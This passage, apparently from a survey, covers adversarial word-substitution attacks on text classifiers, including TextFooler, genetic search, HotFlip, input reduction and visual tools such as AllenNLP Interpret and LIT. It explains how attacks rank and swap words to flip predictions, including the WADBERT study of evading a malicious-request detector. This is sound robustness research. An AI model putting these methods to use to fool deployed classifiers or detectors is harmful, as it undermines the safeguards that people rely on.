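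$$I_w = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{-w})\big) + \big(F_{\bar Y}(X_{-w}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big).$$

With only two labels, one label's probability rises by as much as the other's falls, so a word's score is twice the fall if deleting it changes the predicted label. A word whose deletion lowers Positive from 0.90 to 0.49 changes the label and scores 0.82, while one that lowers it to 0.51 leaves the label unchanged and scores 0.39.

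TextFooler then drops stop words from the list and goes through the rest in order. For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that would change the sentence's meaning too much according to a sentence-similarity model. If any remaining replacement changes the label, the attack uses the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it uses the one that lowers the confidence most, or keeps the original word if none lowers it, and moves to the next word.

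A word can rank first and never appear in the edit record if none of its permitted replacements helps the attack. TextFooler also never replaces stop words, which include "none", a word that can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

*destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) also ranks the words once in one of its attacks on Bangla sentiment classifiers. But each attempt replaces one word in the original sentence, so the ranking determines the order of the attempts and the edits never build up.

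### How one edit can reverse the ranking

Suppose a two-label sentiment model gives "a brilliant, touching and clever film" a probability of 0.90 for Positive. The figures in this example are invented. The probability falls to 0.55 without "brilliant", 0.80 without "touching" and 0.88 without "clever". No deletion changes the label, so the scores are simply the falls:

$$0.90 - 0.55 = 0.35, \qquad 0.90 - 0.80 = 0.10, \qquad 0.90 - 0.88 = 0.02.$$

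The ranking is "brilliant", "touching", "clever".

The attack replaces "brilliant" with "bright", and the probability falls to 0.70. If the attacker now repeats the deletions on the edited text, the model might give 0.65 without "touching" and 0.45 without "clever". The falls are 0.05 and 0.25, so "clever" now ranks above "touching". This can happen when two words supply overlapping evidence. "Clever" added almost nothing while "brilliant" was in the text, but the model depended on it after "brilliant" was replaced.

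An attack with a fixed ranking edits "touching" next anyway. The two edit records might look like this:

| Step | Fixed ranking | Positive | Recomputed ranking | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.90 | | 0.90 |
| 1 | brilliant → bright | 0.70 | brilliant → bright | 0.70 |
| 2 | touching → poignant | 0.66 | clever → crafty | 0.46 |
| 3 | clever → crafty | 0.42 | | |

The attack with the fixed ranking made three edits, one of which was unnecessary. Putting "touching" back into its final text gives the other attack's final text, which the model also labels Negative.

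### Choosing again after every edit

*VertAttack* (Rusert, 2024) describes an attack that writes words vertically, one letter to a line, so that people can still read them but a classifier receives scattered letters. In each round, the attack selects the word with the highest leave-one-out importance and rewrites it vertically. If the label hasn't changed, it starts another round, excluding the words it has already selected. Because it rewrites every selected word the same way, it only has to search for which words to rewrite. On two-label SST, the attack cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 94% to 13.4%. Crowd workers labelled 77% of a sample of altered film reviews correctly, compared with 81% of the originals.

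Rusert does not specify whether the later rounds delete words from the original text or from the partly altered one. If they use the original, they would reproduce the first ranking, and VertAttack's order would be as fixed as TextFooler's.

A full greedy search tries every permitted replacement for every word in the current text, without first deleting words to rank them. It keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence most, then repeats. Its first edit is therefore the most damaging single replacement available. TextFooler's first edit may not be, because deleting a word can lower the confidence a lot even when replacing it with a close synonym has little effect.

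For a 20-word review with ten replacements per word, greedy search runs the model about 200 times to choose each edit. A fixed ranking takes 20 runs to rank the words by deleting each one in turn, then at most 200 more for the entire attack.

Beam search, which HotFlip also uses, keeps several edited texts at each step. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes greedy search as a beam search with a width of one. With a wider beam, the successful text may begin with an edit that ranked only third or fourth at the first step but combined well with later ones. The record of that text shows the order in which its edits were made, but the first one isn't necessarily the best first edit.

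### Genetic attacks have no single order

The genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) begins with 60 copies of the text and makes one edit to each. It picks the word to replace at random, favouring words with many close synonyms, and inserts the suitable synonym that most raises the probability of the wrong label the attacker wants. That probability is the copy's fitness. If the model gives the fittest copy that label, the attack stops.

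Otherwise, the attack creates a new generation. It keeps the fittest copy unchanged and fills the other 59 places with children of two parents each, with fitter copies more likely to be chosen as parents. A child takes each word from one parent at random (crossover), then receives one more random edit (mutation). The attack allows up to 20 generations.

A child can inherit "bright" from one parent and "crafty" from the other. Those edits arose in different copies, so neither was a response to the other. An attacker could log the generation in which each edit first appeared, but that would mostly reflect chance. Whether an edit survives is slightly more informative, since useful edits make a copy fitter, but a useless edit can also survive if it is in the same copy as a useful one.

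In one of Alzantot's examples, an IMDB classifier labelled a film review Negative at 78.0% confidence, then Positive at 59.8% after the attack replaced five words. The attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" twice and to "horrifying" once, "considered" to "regarded", and "kids" to "youngsters". The result doesn't show whether "youngsters" contributed, and finding out would require putting "kids" back and running the model again. The same problem affects the dashboard discussed in the next section, which displays a genetic attack.

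Some attacks do this kind of restoration themselves. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) attacks models that return only a label, so it has no confidence scores to rank words by. The method replaces words at randomly chosen positions, up to 30% of the text, until the label changes. It then restores the original words one at a time, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original in meaning, and stops before the correct label would return. This order does not take into account how much each word affected the model.

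Alzantot and colleagues reported success on 97% of IMDB reviews with 14.7% of the words changed. Their baseline, which made the same kind of edits without breeding, succeeded on 52% with 19% changed. But the baseline also picked its words at random, so the comparison doesn't show that breeding works better than a sensible ranking. Genetic search is still used, as in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), but it is slow. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) reports that it took about 250% more time per text than greedy search, even with only ten copies and ten generations.

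### Reading a documented run

The DeepWordBug run in TextAttack's documentation used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, which averaged 18.97 words. The attack succeeded in 128 of 157 attempts (81.5%). On average, it changed 15.5% of the words and made 32.7 queries (runs of the network).

In a review of average length, 15.5% is about three words. DeepWordBug ranks the words once, before making any edits, by replacing each in turn with a token for unknown words. This takes about 19 queries, so as a rough estimate, more than half of the queries went into the ranking.

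Averages don't show which words changed, in what order, or how the confidence moved from edit to edit. They also hide how the edits were spread over the reviews. The average would be three changed words if every successful attack changed three, but also if 64 attacks changed one word and the other 64 changed five. A network that fails after one misspelling has a different weakness from one that fails only after five, even if both runs give the same summary.

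The documentation gives the averages for "157 successful attacks", but only 128 of the 157 attacks succeeded, so the averages may or may not include the 29 failures. If they do, they measure the effort per attempt, not per success.

A reader needs the edit record of each text to answer such questions. For example, the record of the fixed-ranking attack on "a brilliant, touching and clever film" shows only a small fall, from 0.70 to 0.66, for the second edit, so that edit is worth checking.

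### Does a better ranking make a stronger attack?

*WADBERT* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector of malicious web requests against five attacks on two datasets. A2T-MLM, a white-box attack that ranks words by gradient, had the highest success rates, at 35.10% and 36.30%. TextFooler had the lowest, at 15.83% and 18.60%.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the gradient ranking may explain A2T-MLM's lead, but they attribute TextFooler's poor result to its replacements. TextFooler looks for words with nearby embeddings, whereas A2T-MLM uses a language model to propose words that fit the context. Since the two attacks differ in both ranking and replacements, we can't tell from their results how much the ranking contributed. BAE-R, another attack in the test, also uses contextual replacements and reached only 20.73% and 22.86%, so contextual replacements alone probably don't explain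 the lead. The attacks may also differ in other rules. Luo and colleagues caution that their measurements don't guarantee that an edited request is still valid or still malicious, so some of the requests counted as successes may no longer be harmful.

To isolate the effect of the ranking, Jin and colleagues had TextFooler choose words at random when attacking BERT, while keeping the replacement method and the share of changed words the same. This made the attack much weaker. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on film reviews, from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI.

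Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, also held the permitted replacements constant, but let each attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of options. The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. The figures for words changed cover only reviews that every search attacked successfully.

| Search | Success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
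|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 63.2% | 4.76% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% | 4.46% | 9,674 |
| Fixed ranking by deletion | 54.3% | 9.38% | 238 |
| Fixed ranking by gradient | 53.7% | 9.10% | 94 |
| Random order | 53.9% | 11.16% | 118 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 6.70% | 8,257 |

Random order succeeded almost as often as ranking by deletion. This doesn't contradict Jin's result, because the random attack could make up for poor choices by changing more words. But when the replacements came from HowNet, another database of word meanings, random order succeeded on only 72.3% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 91.9% for ranking by deletion. The edited text had to stay similar to the original, so useless early edits probably used up some of the allowed change.

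On these reviews, greedy search changed on average about half as many words as either fixed ranking, so the record of a fixed-ranking attack was about twice as long as necessary.

The results give little support to the idea that gradients rank words better. Yoo and colleagues compared rankings in 15 combinations of model, dataset and replacement rules. In 12 of them, ranking by deletion or by unknown-word tokens did at least as well as ranking by gradient. When they attacked BERT on SNLI with HowNet replacements, attacks succeeded 68.4% of the time with the gradient ranking and 82.6% with random order. The clear advantage of the gradient ranking was that it needed few queries. The datasets contained English reviews and sentence pairs, so a detector of web requests might behave differently, but crediting A2T-MLM's lead to its ranking would require a separate test. No later study appears to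 have repeated the comparison on models much larger than BERT.

### How much did the first edit matter?

An edit record shows what the search did. An edit can come first because deleting the original word had a large effect, because the replacement had a large effect, or by chance, so the first entry is not necessarily the main cause of the error.

The fall in confidence beside each entry depends on the edits already in place, so it is not a reliable measure of importance either. In the two-edit attack on "a brilliant, touching and clever film", "bright" lowered the probability by 0.20 and "crafty" then lowered it by 0.24. If "crafty" alone would have lowered it only from 0.90 to 0.87, then with the order reversed, "crafty" would lower it by 0.03 and "bright" by 0.41, although the final text and its score of 0.46 would be the same.

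One remedy is to average each edit's effect over the possible orders, which gives the edit's Shapley value: 0.305 for "bright" and 0.135 for "crafty". Computing this exactly for ten edits requires running the model on all 1,024 combinations of edited and original words. Restoring one original word at a time takes only ten runs and shows which edits the wrong label still depends on. However, like leave-one-out importance, it misses edits that can substitute for each other.

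Attacks that rank words by importance can also miss the word that matters. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) give the example "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers", which a classifier labelled negative. The highest importance scores were for "movie" (14.1), "not" (13.1) and "hate" (11.1). A ranked attack replaced all three, even changing "not" to "really", but the label stayed negative. Ni's attack, which samples combinations of words and then tries to restore some of them, replaced only "because" with "as", and the label changed to positive. "Because" had a score of −0.1, so a reader of the failed attack's record would have had no reason to look at it. Ni and colleagues chose the example to promote their method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

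## Tools that display an attack on a single text

A HotFlip attack produces the gradient at every word, a score for each possible replacement, and the model's output before and after each change. Displays differ in how much of this they show. The simplest show the original text, the altered text and the new label. The most elaborate one colours each word in up to three ways and lets the user undo the attack's edits. Developers offer these tools for finding faults in models, but few have checked whether people find more faults when they use them.

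### From input to screen in AllenNLP Interpret

The film review about two lovers comes from AllenNLP Interpret, a toolkit that Wallace and colleagues released in 2019 with a public demonstration website. When a visitor typed in a text, the toolkit ran the model on it and treated the model's prediction, here Positive, as the correct label. It needed a label to compute the loss, and the visitor's text didn't come with one. Using the prediction also suits the toolkit's purpose of explaining the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

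Some models make several predictions for one text. A named-entity model, for example, tags the people, organisations and places in a sentence. For these models, the toolkit makes a separate labelled copy of the text for each tag, so the user can examine one tag at a time.

The toolkit next obtains the gradient. Every model built with the AllenNLP library uses the same kind of component to turn tokens into embeddings, and the toolkit attaches a small piece of code to that component to record the gradient as it passes back through. This method works regardless of how the rest of the model works, so the same few functions served six tasks, including sentiment classification and reading comprehension.

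According to AllenNLP's documentation, the attack then flips the token whose gradient has the largest norm, using HotFlip's estimate to pick the replacement. If the prediction stays the same, it moves on to another token, and it never flips the same token twice.

This rule is simpler than the one Ebrahimi and colleagues derived, which compares every pair of position and replacement. AllenNLP's version chooses the position before it considers any replacement, so it can flip a word that has a large gradient but no useful substitute. The toolkit's plain-gradient saliency map also ranks words by this norm, using the same label. The first word the attack flips is therefore the darkest word on that map, unless the darkest is a token that the attack skips, such as a punctuation mark. In the film review, "anyone" must have had a larger gradient than "interesting" or "recommend". Because the map and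 the attack use the same calculation, one does not confirm the other when they pick out the same word.

The attack skips punctuation and special tokens, but the documentation describes no rule that a replacement must match the original word's meaning or part of speech. That explains how "inadequate" could replace "anyone".

The results panel shows the original text, the flipped text and the line "Prediction changed to: Negative". It doesn't show the model's confidence, so a visitor can't tell a narrow change from a decisive one. If the attack flips several words, the panel doesn't show the order of the flips. The visitor can see which words changed but has to look at the separate saliency maps for clues about why.

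### Choosing the new label

An untargeted flip aims for any change of prediction, while a targeted flip aims for a particular one. Write $\hat y$ for the model's current prediction and $t$ for the label the user wants. At the chosen position $i$, the two attacks look for

$$\max_b \; (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_i} J(\hat y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_b \; (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_i} J(t).$$

The untargeted attack raises the loss for the current label, and the targeted attack lowers the loss for the target label. With only two labels, both attacks choose the same flips, since one probability rises as the other falls, but they can differ with the four labels of AG News. An untargeted attack on a World item succeeds if the model gives it any other label, while an attack targeting Business succeeds only if the model labels it Business.

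Targeted flips are more interesting for models with thousands of possible outputs. Wallace and colleagues had BERT fill the gap in "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". BERT's top prediction was "nurse", at 47.1%, followed by "woman" at 16.4% and "doctor" at 10.0%. The saliency map shaded "her" and "emergency". A user could set "doctor" as the target and see which word the attack changes. If replacing "her" with "his" were enough to make BERT predict "doctor", that would be direct evidence that its original prediction depended on the pronoun.

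### Flips for ELMo and BERT

HotFlip's estimate needs an embedding $e_b$ for every candidate word. Older models keep these in a fixed table, but BERT and ELMo, a language model from 2018, compute a word's representation from the sentence around it. "Bank" therefore has one representation beside "river" and another beside "loan". A table of these would need an entry for every word in every possible sentence.

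Wallace and colleagues get around this by using the last layer that context doesn't affect. In ELMo, this is a small network that reads a word's characters. The toolkit passes a list of words through that network once and stores the results as a fixed matrix, which the attack can search like an ordinary table. The candidates are therefore the same for every sentence, but their scores depend on the sentence under attack because the gradient is backpropagated through all the later layers, which do mix in context.

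The matrix uses a lot of memory, so AllenNLP limits it to 5,000 tokens by default. An attack on ELMo can fail because the word that would have worked isn't among those tokens.

### A dashboard for repairing attacked text

A display like AllenNLP's leaves the user with whatever text the attack produced, even if it reads oddly. Laughlin, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *A Visual Analytics Framework for Adversarial Text Generation*, built a dashboard for correcting such text. They argue that people find it hard to write adversarial texts from scratch but easy to choose the best of several options. A genetic attack based on the one by Alzantot and colleagues searches for adversarial texts using only a numerical score from the classifier, and a person then corrects the resulting text.

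The user sets the number of generations, the population size and a stopping condition, such as a target score or a time limit. As the attack runs, a line chart shows the score, and the fittest copy from each generation appears beside the original text. Words the attack has replaced are blue in the original. Pointing at a word in either text highlights its counterpart in the other.

The sample review begins "This is not a very good movie" and ends by calling the film "a big disappointment". The attack changes "This" to "Clearly", "awful" to "abysmal", "definitely" to "certainly", and "a big disappointment" to "a huge surprise". The classifier labels the new version positive.

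The dashboard can mark the words of the attacked text in three ways, separately or together.

A word's opacity shows how much the attack would gain from one further edit, replacing that word with its nearest neighbour in embedding space (for example, "bad" with "terrible"). The dashboard tries each replacement in turn and runs the classifier again to see how the score changes. Words whose replacement would help the attack look solid, such as "clearly" and "certainly", while others, such as "acting" and "story", look faint. A word that the classifier relies on heavily can still look faint if its nearest neighbour has the same effect, so the display is not a saliency map, although it is easy to mistake for one.

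The background colour, from dark blue to bright yellow, shows the probability that the attack will select the word. This probability depends on how many close neighbours the word has, so "very", which has many, gets a bright background. The calculation does not use the classifier, so a yellow background gives no information about the model.

The colour of the letters shows how well each word fits its context according to a language model, with poor fits in blue. "Abysmal" is one of the worst fits in the sample, probably because the word is rare, though "one of the most abysmal movies" is good English. Replacing "disappointment" with "surprise" is a more serious fault because it removes the criticism. In Laughlin's account, the user notices this fault by reading the text.

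### Choosing a replacement and going back

Clicking on a word opens a scatterplot of possible replacements. The horizontal axis shows similarity to the current word, based on distance in embedding space, and the vertical axis shows how well the replacement fits the surrounding words. Both run from 0 to 1. Colour shows the change in the classifier's score, and brighter words are better for the attack. An ideal replacement would be a bright word in the top right-hand corner.

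For "awful", the plot shows "terrible" and "horrible", which are good synonyms but lower the score. For "disappointment", no candidate is both similar and a good fit, but the user can type in a word instead. The dashboard locks any word the user has edited, so a further round of the attack can't undo the repair.

An event log records every generation of the attack and every edit by the user. Each row shows the time, a description, the number of words swapped so far, the classifier's score and the word mover's distance from the original. Word mover's distance matches the words of one text with those of another and adds up how far apart they are in embedding space, so two identical texts have a distance of zero. Clicking a row restores the text as it was at that point.

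The log is close to an edit record only for the user's changes, each of which has its own row. A row for the attack describes the fittest copy in a generation. That copy may have inherited edits from two parents, so two neighbouring rows can differ by several words that no single step introduced.

After the repairs in Laughlin's example, the score falls below the threshold for a positive label. The user then looks for a word that is both solid and bright, finds "movie" and tries replacements for it. The example is only meant to show how to use the dashboard, but the attack's success in it depended on edits that a careful reader would reject.

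### The "It" that escaped the stop list

Laughlin and colleagues also describe using the dashboard to debug an attack. In their example, the user turns on the background colours and sees that one "It" in the review has a high probability of selection, while other instances of "it" have low probabilities. This is strange because "it" is on the stop list, the list of words that the attack must leave alone. The user then realises that this "It" starts a sentence. The stop list contained the lowercase "it", and the attack treated "It" as a different word. The user can add the capitalised form or make the list ignore capitals.

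The colours helped here because the user could compare them with what they already expected. A success rate would not have revealed the mistake, since an attack that wastes some of its edits on "It" can still succeed. But the mistake was in the attack's code, so finding it taught the user nothing about the classifier.

Reading two of the markings together can reveal a subtler problem. In the same review, "acting" is faint but bright, so the attack is likely to change it for little gain. The word "boring" is solid but dark, so the attack will probably miss a useful edit. An earlier picture in the paper gives "acting" very few replacements, and Laughlin and colleagues don't explain the difference. The user could adjust the probabilities to favour words like "boring", which would make the genetic attack more like the ranked attacks of the previous section.

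### Comparing three classifiers on IMDB

The paper's only quantitative test ran the attack for ten generations on IMDB reviews against three sentiment classifiers. The first, VADER, adds up scores from a list of words that people rated. The second is an ordinary recurrent network. The third, ULMFiT, is a recurrent network trained on a large body of general text and then on film reviews. Without an attack, VADER's accuracy was 59%, the ordinary recurrent network's was 84% and ULMFiT's was 95.4%.

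| | VADER | ULMFiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 59% | 95.4% |
| Words swapped | about 5% | over 20% |
| Word mover's distance | 0.091 | 0.289 |

Laughlin and colleagues conclude that VADER is the least robust of the three classifiers and ULMFiT the most, because the attack had to change ULMFiT's reviews much more. The figures don't establish this ranking, because they describe the text after ten generations rather than when each classifier reached the same score, and the paper gives no success rates. Some of the heavily edited ULMFiT reviews may be failed attacks, in which case 20% understates how much a successful attack would need to change. VADER also mislabelled about two in five reviews before the attack began, and it isn't clear whether the attack excluded them.

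The results do support the paper's more practical point that the reviews altered to fool the strongest classifier probably contain the most mistakes for a person to correct, since the attack made about four times as many swaps against that classifier. Both figures are from 2019, and neither ULMFiT nor VADER is a transformer. No later study appears to have used the dashboard on one.

### Testing a hunch by editing

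AllenNLP's panel and Laughlin's dashboard both start from an automatic attack. Other tools let users make their own edits to test an idea about the model.

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes LIT, a browser-based tool from Google. LIT can generate edited texts with HotFlip, by translating a sentence into another language and back, or with a rule such as replacing "great" with "terrible". The user can also type in a change. New texts go to a holding area, where the user can correct their labels before adding them to the dataset, for example when changing "good" to "bad" has reversed the meaning. LIT records which original each edited text came from and can show the two side by side, with a prediction and a saliency map for each.

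In one case study, Tenney and colleagues examined whether a BERT sentiment classifier understood negation. The classifier correctly labelled all 56 sentences they found in SST that contained "not". They then looked at one of these, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which the classifier labelled negative. Saliency maps suggested that "not" and "ultimate" mattered most, so they edited those words. Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. A reader would expect both changes.

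In another screenshot, two sentiment classifiers disagree about a sentence, but their gradient saliency maps highlight the same tokens. A user could not tell from the maps alone which classifier is wrong.

LIT can also show whether a fault found in one text is common. Tenney and colleagues used it to examine a model that decides which person a pronoun refers to. They compared pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun, then calculated accuracy over a group of examples. For occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women, the model correctly linked male pronouns to the worker 83% of the time, but female pronouns only 37.5% of the time. LIT can handle about 10,000 examples at once, so it suits a test set better than a full training set.

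*QADiver* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2018) is a similar tool for reading comprehension, built around SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. The user double-clicks a word in the question or passage and types a replacement. The tool then displays the new answer and scores it against the correct one. Instead of editing texts one by one, the user can write a rule in terms of words and parts of speech and apply it repeatedly. QADiver also includes ready-made rules designed to preserve meaning.

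QADiver also displays a heatmap of attention, the weights with which the model combines information from question words and passage words. A second heatmap shows the model's certainty about each candidate answer, including "no answer". This is more informative than AllenNLP's single line about the new prediction, because it can show that an edit has raised the model's certainty about a wrong answer almost to the level of the predicted one, even when the prediction hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues give no examples of faults found with QADiver and did not test it with users.

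### Writing questions against a model

The most substantial evidence about people using such a display comes from *Trick Me If You Can*, in which Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) asked enthusiasts of Quizbowl, an academic quiz competition, to write questions that people could answer but a computer could not. In Quizbowl, a reader goes through a paragraph of clues, starting with the hardest, and a player may interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The writers tried to make the computer answer wrongly or as late as possible.

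As an author typed, the interface displayed the model's top five guesses and showed where in the question its top guess became correct. It also highlighted the words that influenced the guess most. For one of the two models, a recurrent network, it identified these words using the product of embedding and gradient. The other model was a search system that looked for matching text, so the interface highlighted the words that matched.

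Wallace and colleagues describe how a writer revises a question whose answer is the composer Brahms. The writer first mentions Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the system answers correctly at once. Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so the writer replaces it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", and the system guesses Chopin. A later clue contains the title "Variations on a Theme", which lets the system answer correctly again. The writer translates the title into German, and the system fails.

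The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. Those from the first round targeted the search system. A neural network that the writers had never seen answered 32.4% of these first-round questions correctly, compared with 54.1% of ordinary questions. At a test event, human players answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions and 84.2% of the ordinary ones correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the adversarial questions earlier. A strong computer system that had beaten a team of experts by 475 to 200 on ordinary questions lost to a comparable team by 300 to 30 on adversarial ones.

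The questions exposed different kinds of weakness. Those written against the search system were also difficult for the neural networks, but those written against the recurrent network left the search system largely unaffected. One reason is that an added clue could disrupt the recurrent network without affecting the search system. After an author added a clue about "the history of shaving" to a question about Tiananmen Square, the network no longer responded to a phrase it had recognised before.

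### Did the highlighted words help?

Wallace and colleagues looked through the edit logs and interviewed some of the question writers to find out how they used the highlights. In one question, the interface highlighted "ellipse" and "parabola". The writer cut the phrase that contained them and added a formula for the volume of a cone, and the search system's answer changed from "conic section" to "sphere". In another, replacing the highlighted word "molecules" with "species" fooled the model.

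The highlights didn't always help authors fool the model. One author repeatedly edited the highlighted words in a question aimed at the recurrent network, but gave up because the network still answered correctly. The highlighting estimates the effect of removing a word, which can differ from the effect of rewriting it.

In the interviews, several authors agreed that the tool was most useful for revealing "stock" clues, which recur often in past questions. One had written a clue about Kraków becoming a free city without realising that it was a stock clue, and the model recognised it immediately. Such discoveries are about the training data as much as the model, and an author could have made this one from the model's guesses alone, by noticing when the right answer appeared.

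The main weakness of *Trick Me If You Can* as evidence for highlighting is that all the question writers saw both the model's guesses and the highlighted words. No comparison group wrote without the highlights, so the study cannot separate their effect from that of the guesses. A sample of 100 questions also suggests that many successes did not depend on finding the influential word. About 26% used clues that the model had never seen, which an experienced writer can supply without help. The largest group, 38%, used paraphrases, for which the highlights could have been more useful because they mark the wording to avoid. In 2024, *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing* tried a different design for the same task.

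### Which tools survive in 2026

The AllenNLP website is the best known of these displays, but its software is no longer supported. Its maintainers stopped adding features to the library and offered to fix bugs only until 16 December 2022. The code for the demonstration pages has been read-only since 20 January 2023 and is no longer maintained. Researchers can still run HotFlip and input reduction with TextAttack, which has recipes for both, but without AllenNLP's display.

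LIT has lasted longer. It is now called the Learning Interpretability Tool and handles images and tables as well as text. Its project page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* by Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR), still described it as under active development in March 2026. But the newest version, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, came out on 20 December 2024, so development seems to have slowed. The current state of QADiver, Laughlin's dashboard and the Quizbowl interface is unclear.

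Version 1.3 of LIT (release notes on SourceForge, 2024) also lets users examine prompts for generative models such as Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. A salience display shades the parts of a prompt that most influenced a chosen part of the answer. This helps a user see why a prompt produced a bad answer, but the display does not search for the smallest edit that would produce one. Other research prototypes have offered HotFlip replacements to people assessing a model's risks, or charted how a large language model's answers change as parts of a text are removed. None of them seems to have become a standard replacement for the AllenNLP pages.

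### Evidence that displays help people find faults

| Tool | Who makes the edits | What the user sees | Tests with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenNLP Interpret | Algorithm | Both texts and the new label | None reported |
| Laughlin's dashboard | Algorithm, then user | Three word markings, replacements, event log | Planned |
| LIT | Algorithm or user | Predictions and saliency maps side by side | None in the 2020 paper |
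| QADiver | User, directly or by rule | New answer, its score, attention | None reported |
| Quizbowl interface | User | Top five guesses and highlighted words | Edit logs and interviews |

No published study appears to have compared people looking for faults in a text model with and without one of these displays. Most of the evidence consists of faults that the tools' developers found themselves. Wallace and colleagues, for example, used AllenNLP Interpret to trace a mistaken Positive to the phrase "tony hawk style", and found an entailment model that inferred a contradiction from the word "politics". These examples show that the tool can reveal a fault to someone who knows the tool well, but not how often a user would draw the wrong conclusion from a convincing map, because developers have little reason to publish those cases.

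Laughlin and colleagues planned a study, not yet carried out, in which crowd workers would rate the quality of texts from the attack alone and of texts that a person had then corrected on the dashboard. This would measure whether human correction improves the writing, which seems likely, but not whether the colours and the scatterplot help, since a person with a plain text editor might do as well. In July 2022, PAIR asked on its mailing list for volunteers for a user study as part of its work on improving LIT. The announcement did not mention attacks on text.

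A small change to the Quizbowl set-up could make it a much better test. One group of question writers would see the model's guesses and the highlighted words, and a second group of equal size would see only the guesses. A third group might see random highlights, in case any marking encourages people to edit more. Each group would spend the same amount of time with the same model, and the experimenters would then count the questions that fooled it, leaving out those that human players could not answer either.

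## What remains when unimportant words are removed

The AllenNLP demonstration pages offered a second attack alongside HotFlip, called input reduction, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2018. It repeatedly deletes the least important word from a text, as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They used it to test importance scores. If the scores are right, the words left at the end should justify the prediction. But their reading-comprehension model still gave the right answer when the question about Astor's money was reduced to the word "did".

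### The algorithm

Write $y$ for the model's prediction on the full text. Input reduction repeats three steps:

1. Score every remaining word by leave-one-out importance or by the product of embedding and gradient.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shorter text. If it still predicts $y$, go back to step 1. If not, put the word back and stop.

Because the lowest score can be negative, the model's confidence can be higher on the reduced text than on the original. In the Astor example, confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

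The procedure does not use the correct answer, so it preserves wrong predictions as well as right ones. In tasks with two inputs, Feng and colleagues shortened only one. They cut words from the question in SQuAD and in VQA, a dataset of questions about images, and from the hypothesis in SNLI, leaving the passage, image and premise unchanged. For SQuAD, the model had to keep marking exactly the same span.

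Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can end the process too early, because deleting the second-lowest might have preserved the prediction. A beam search deals with this by trying up to five of the lowest-scoring words at each step and keeping several shortened versions. The beam width is $\max(1, \min(5, L-3))$, where $L$ is the number of words left, so it falls to three when six words are left and to one when four are left.

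The models were recurrent networks of the time. The search for words to remove cut SQuAD questions to an average of 2.27 words, SNLI hypotheses to 1.50 and VQA questions to 2.30. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

### Why it counts as an attack

Unlike HotFlip, which searches for a small edit that wrongly changes the prediction, input reduction searches for large cuts to the text that should change the prediction but don't. Wallace and colleagues class input reduction as an adversarial attack because the reduced texts are usually nonsensical but still receive confident predictions.

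That reason doesn't apply to every reduction. In AllenNLP's named-entity example, "in downtown" was enough to preserve a Location tag, which is a sensible clue. The word "at" was enough to preserve an Organization tag, although "at" can just as well come before a place or a time. The algorithm did the same thing in both cases, so a success rate computed from the model's outputs would not be enough to tell them apart. Only a person can judge whether the remaining words justify the prediction.

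### The Broncos question

One SQuAD passage describes where two American football teams prepared for the Super Bowl. The Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model correctly answered "Stanford University" at every step of the reduction below. Each line gives the model's confidence in the start and in the end of the answer.

| Question | Start | End | Next word deleted |
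|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

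"Broncos" had the lowest score of the nine words, so it was removed first. Without it, a reader could not tell which team the question was about, but the confidences hardly changed until "Where" was removed. The model picks the span with the highest product of the two probabilities. That product was 0.80 for the full question and 0.84 for "Where did practice Super?". It fell to 0.20 without "Where", but no other span scored higher.

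The wording of the passage may explain this. "Practiced at" comes directly before "Stanford University", while the sentence about the Panthers has "practice" only as part of a facility's name. A model that picks the place next to the question's verb would find Stanford without using the team's name. A simple check would be to ask the model where the Panthers practised. If it still answered "Stanford University", it would be ignoring the team's name.

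A leave-one-out map of the full question would also have revealed this fault by leaving "Broncos" unshaded. Feng and colleagues therefore attribute the fault to the model, not the map. Input reduction is more useful when a fault appears only after several harmless deletions, since a map of the original text can't show it.

### What human judges made of the reduced texts

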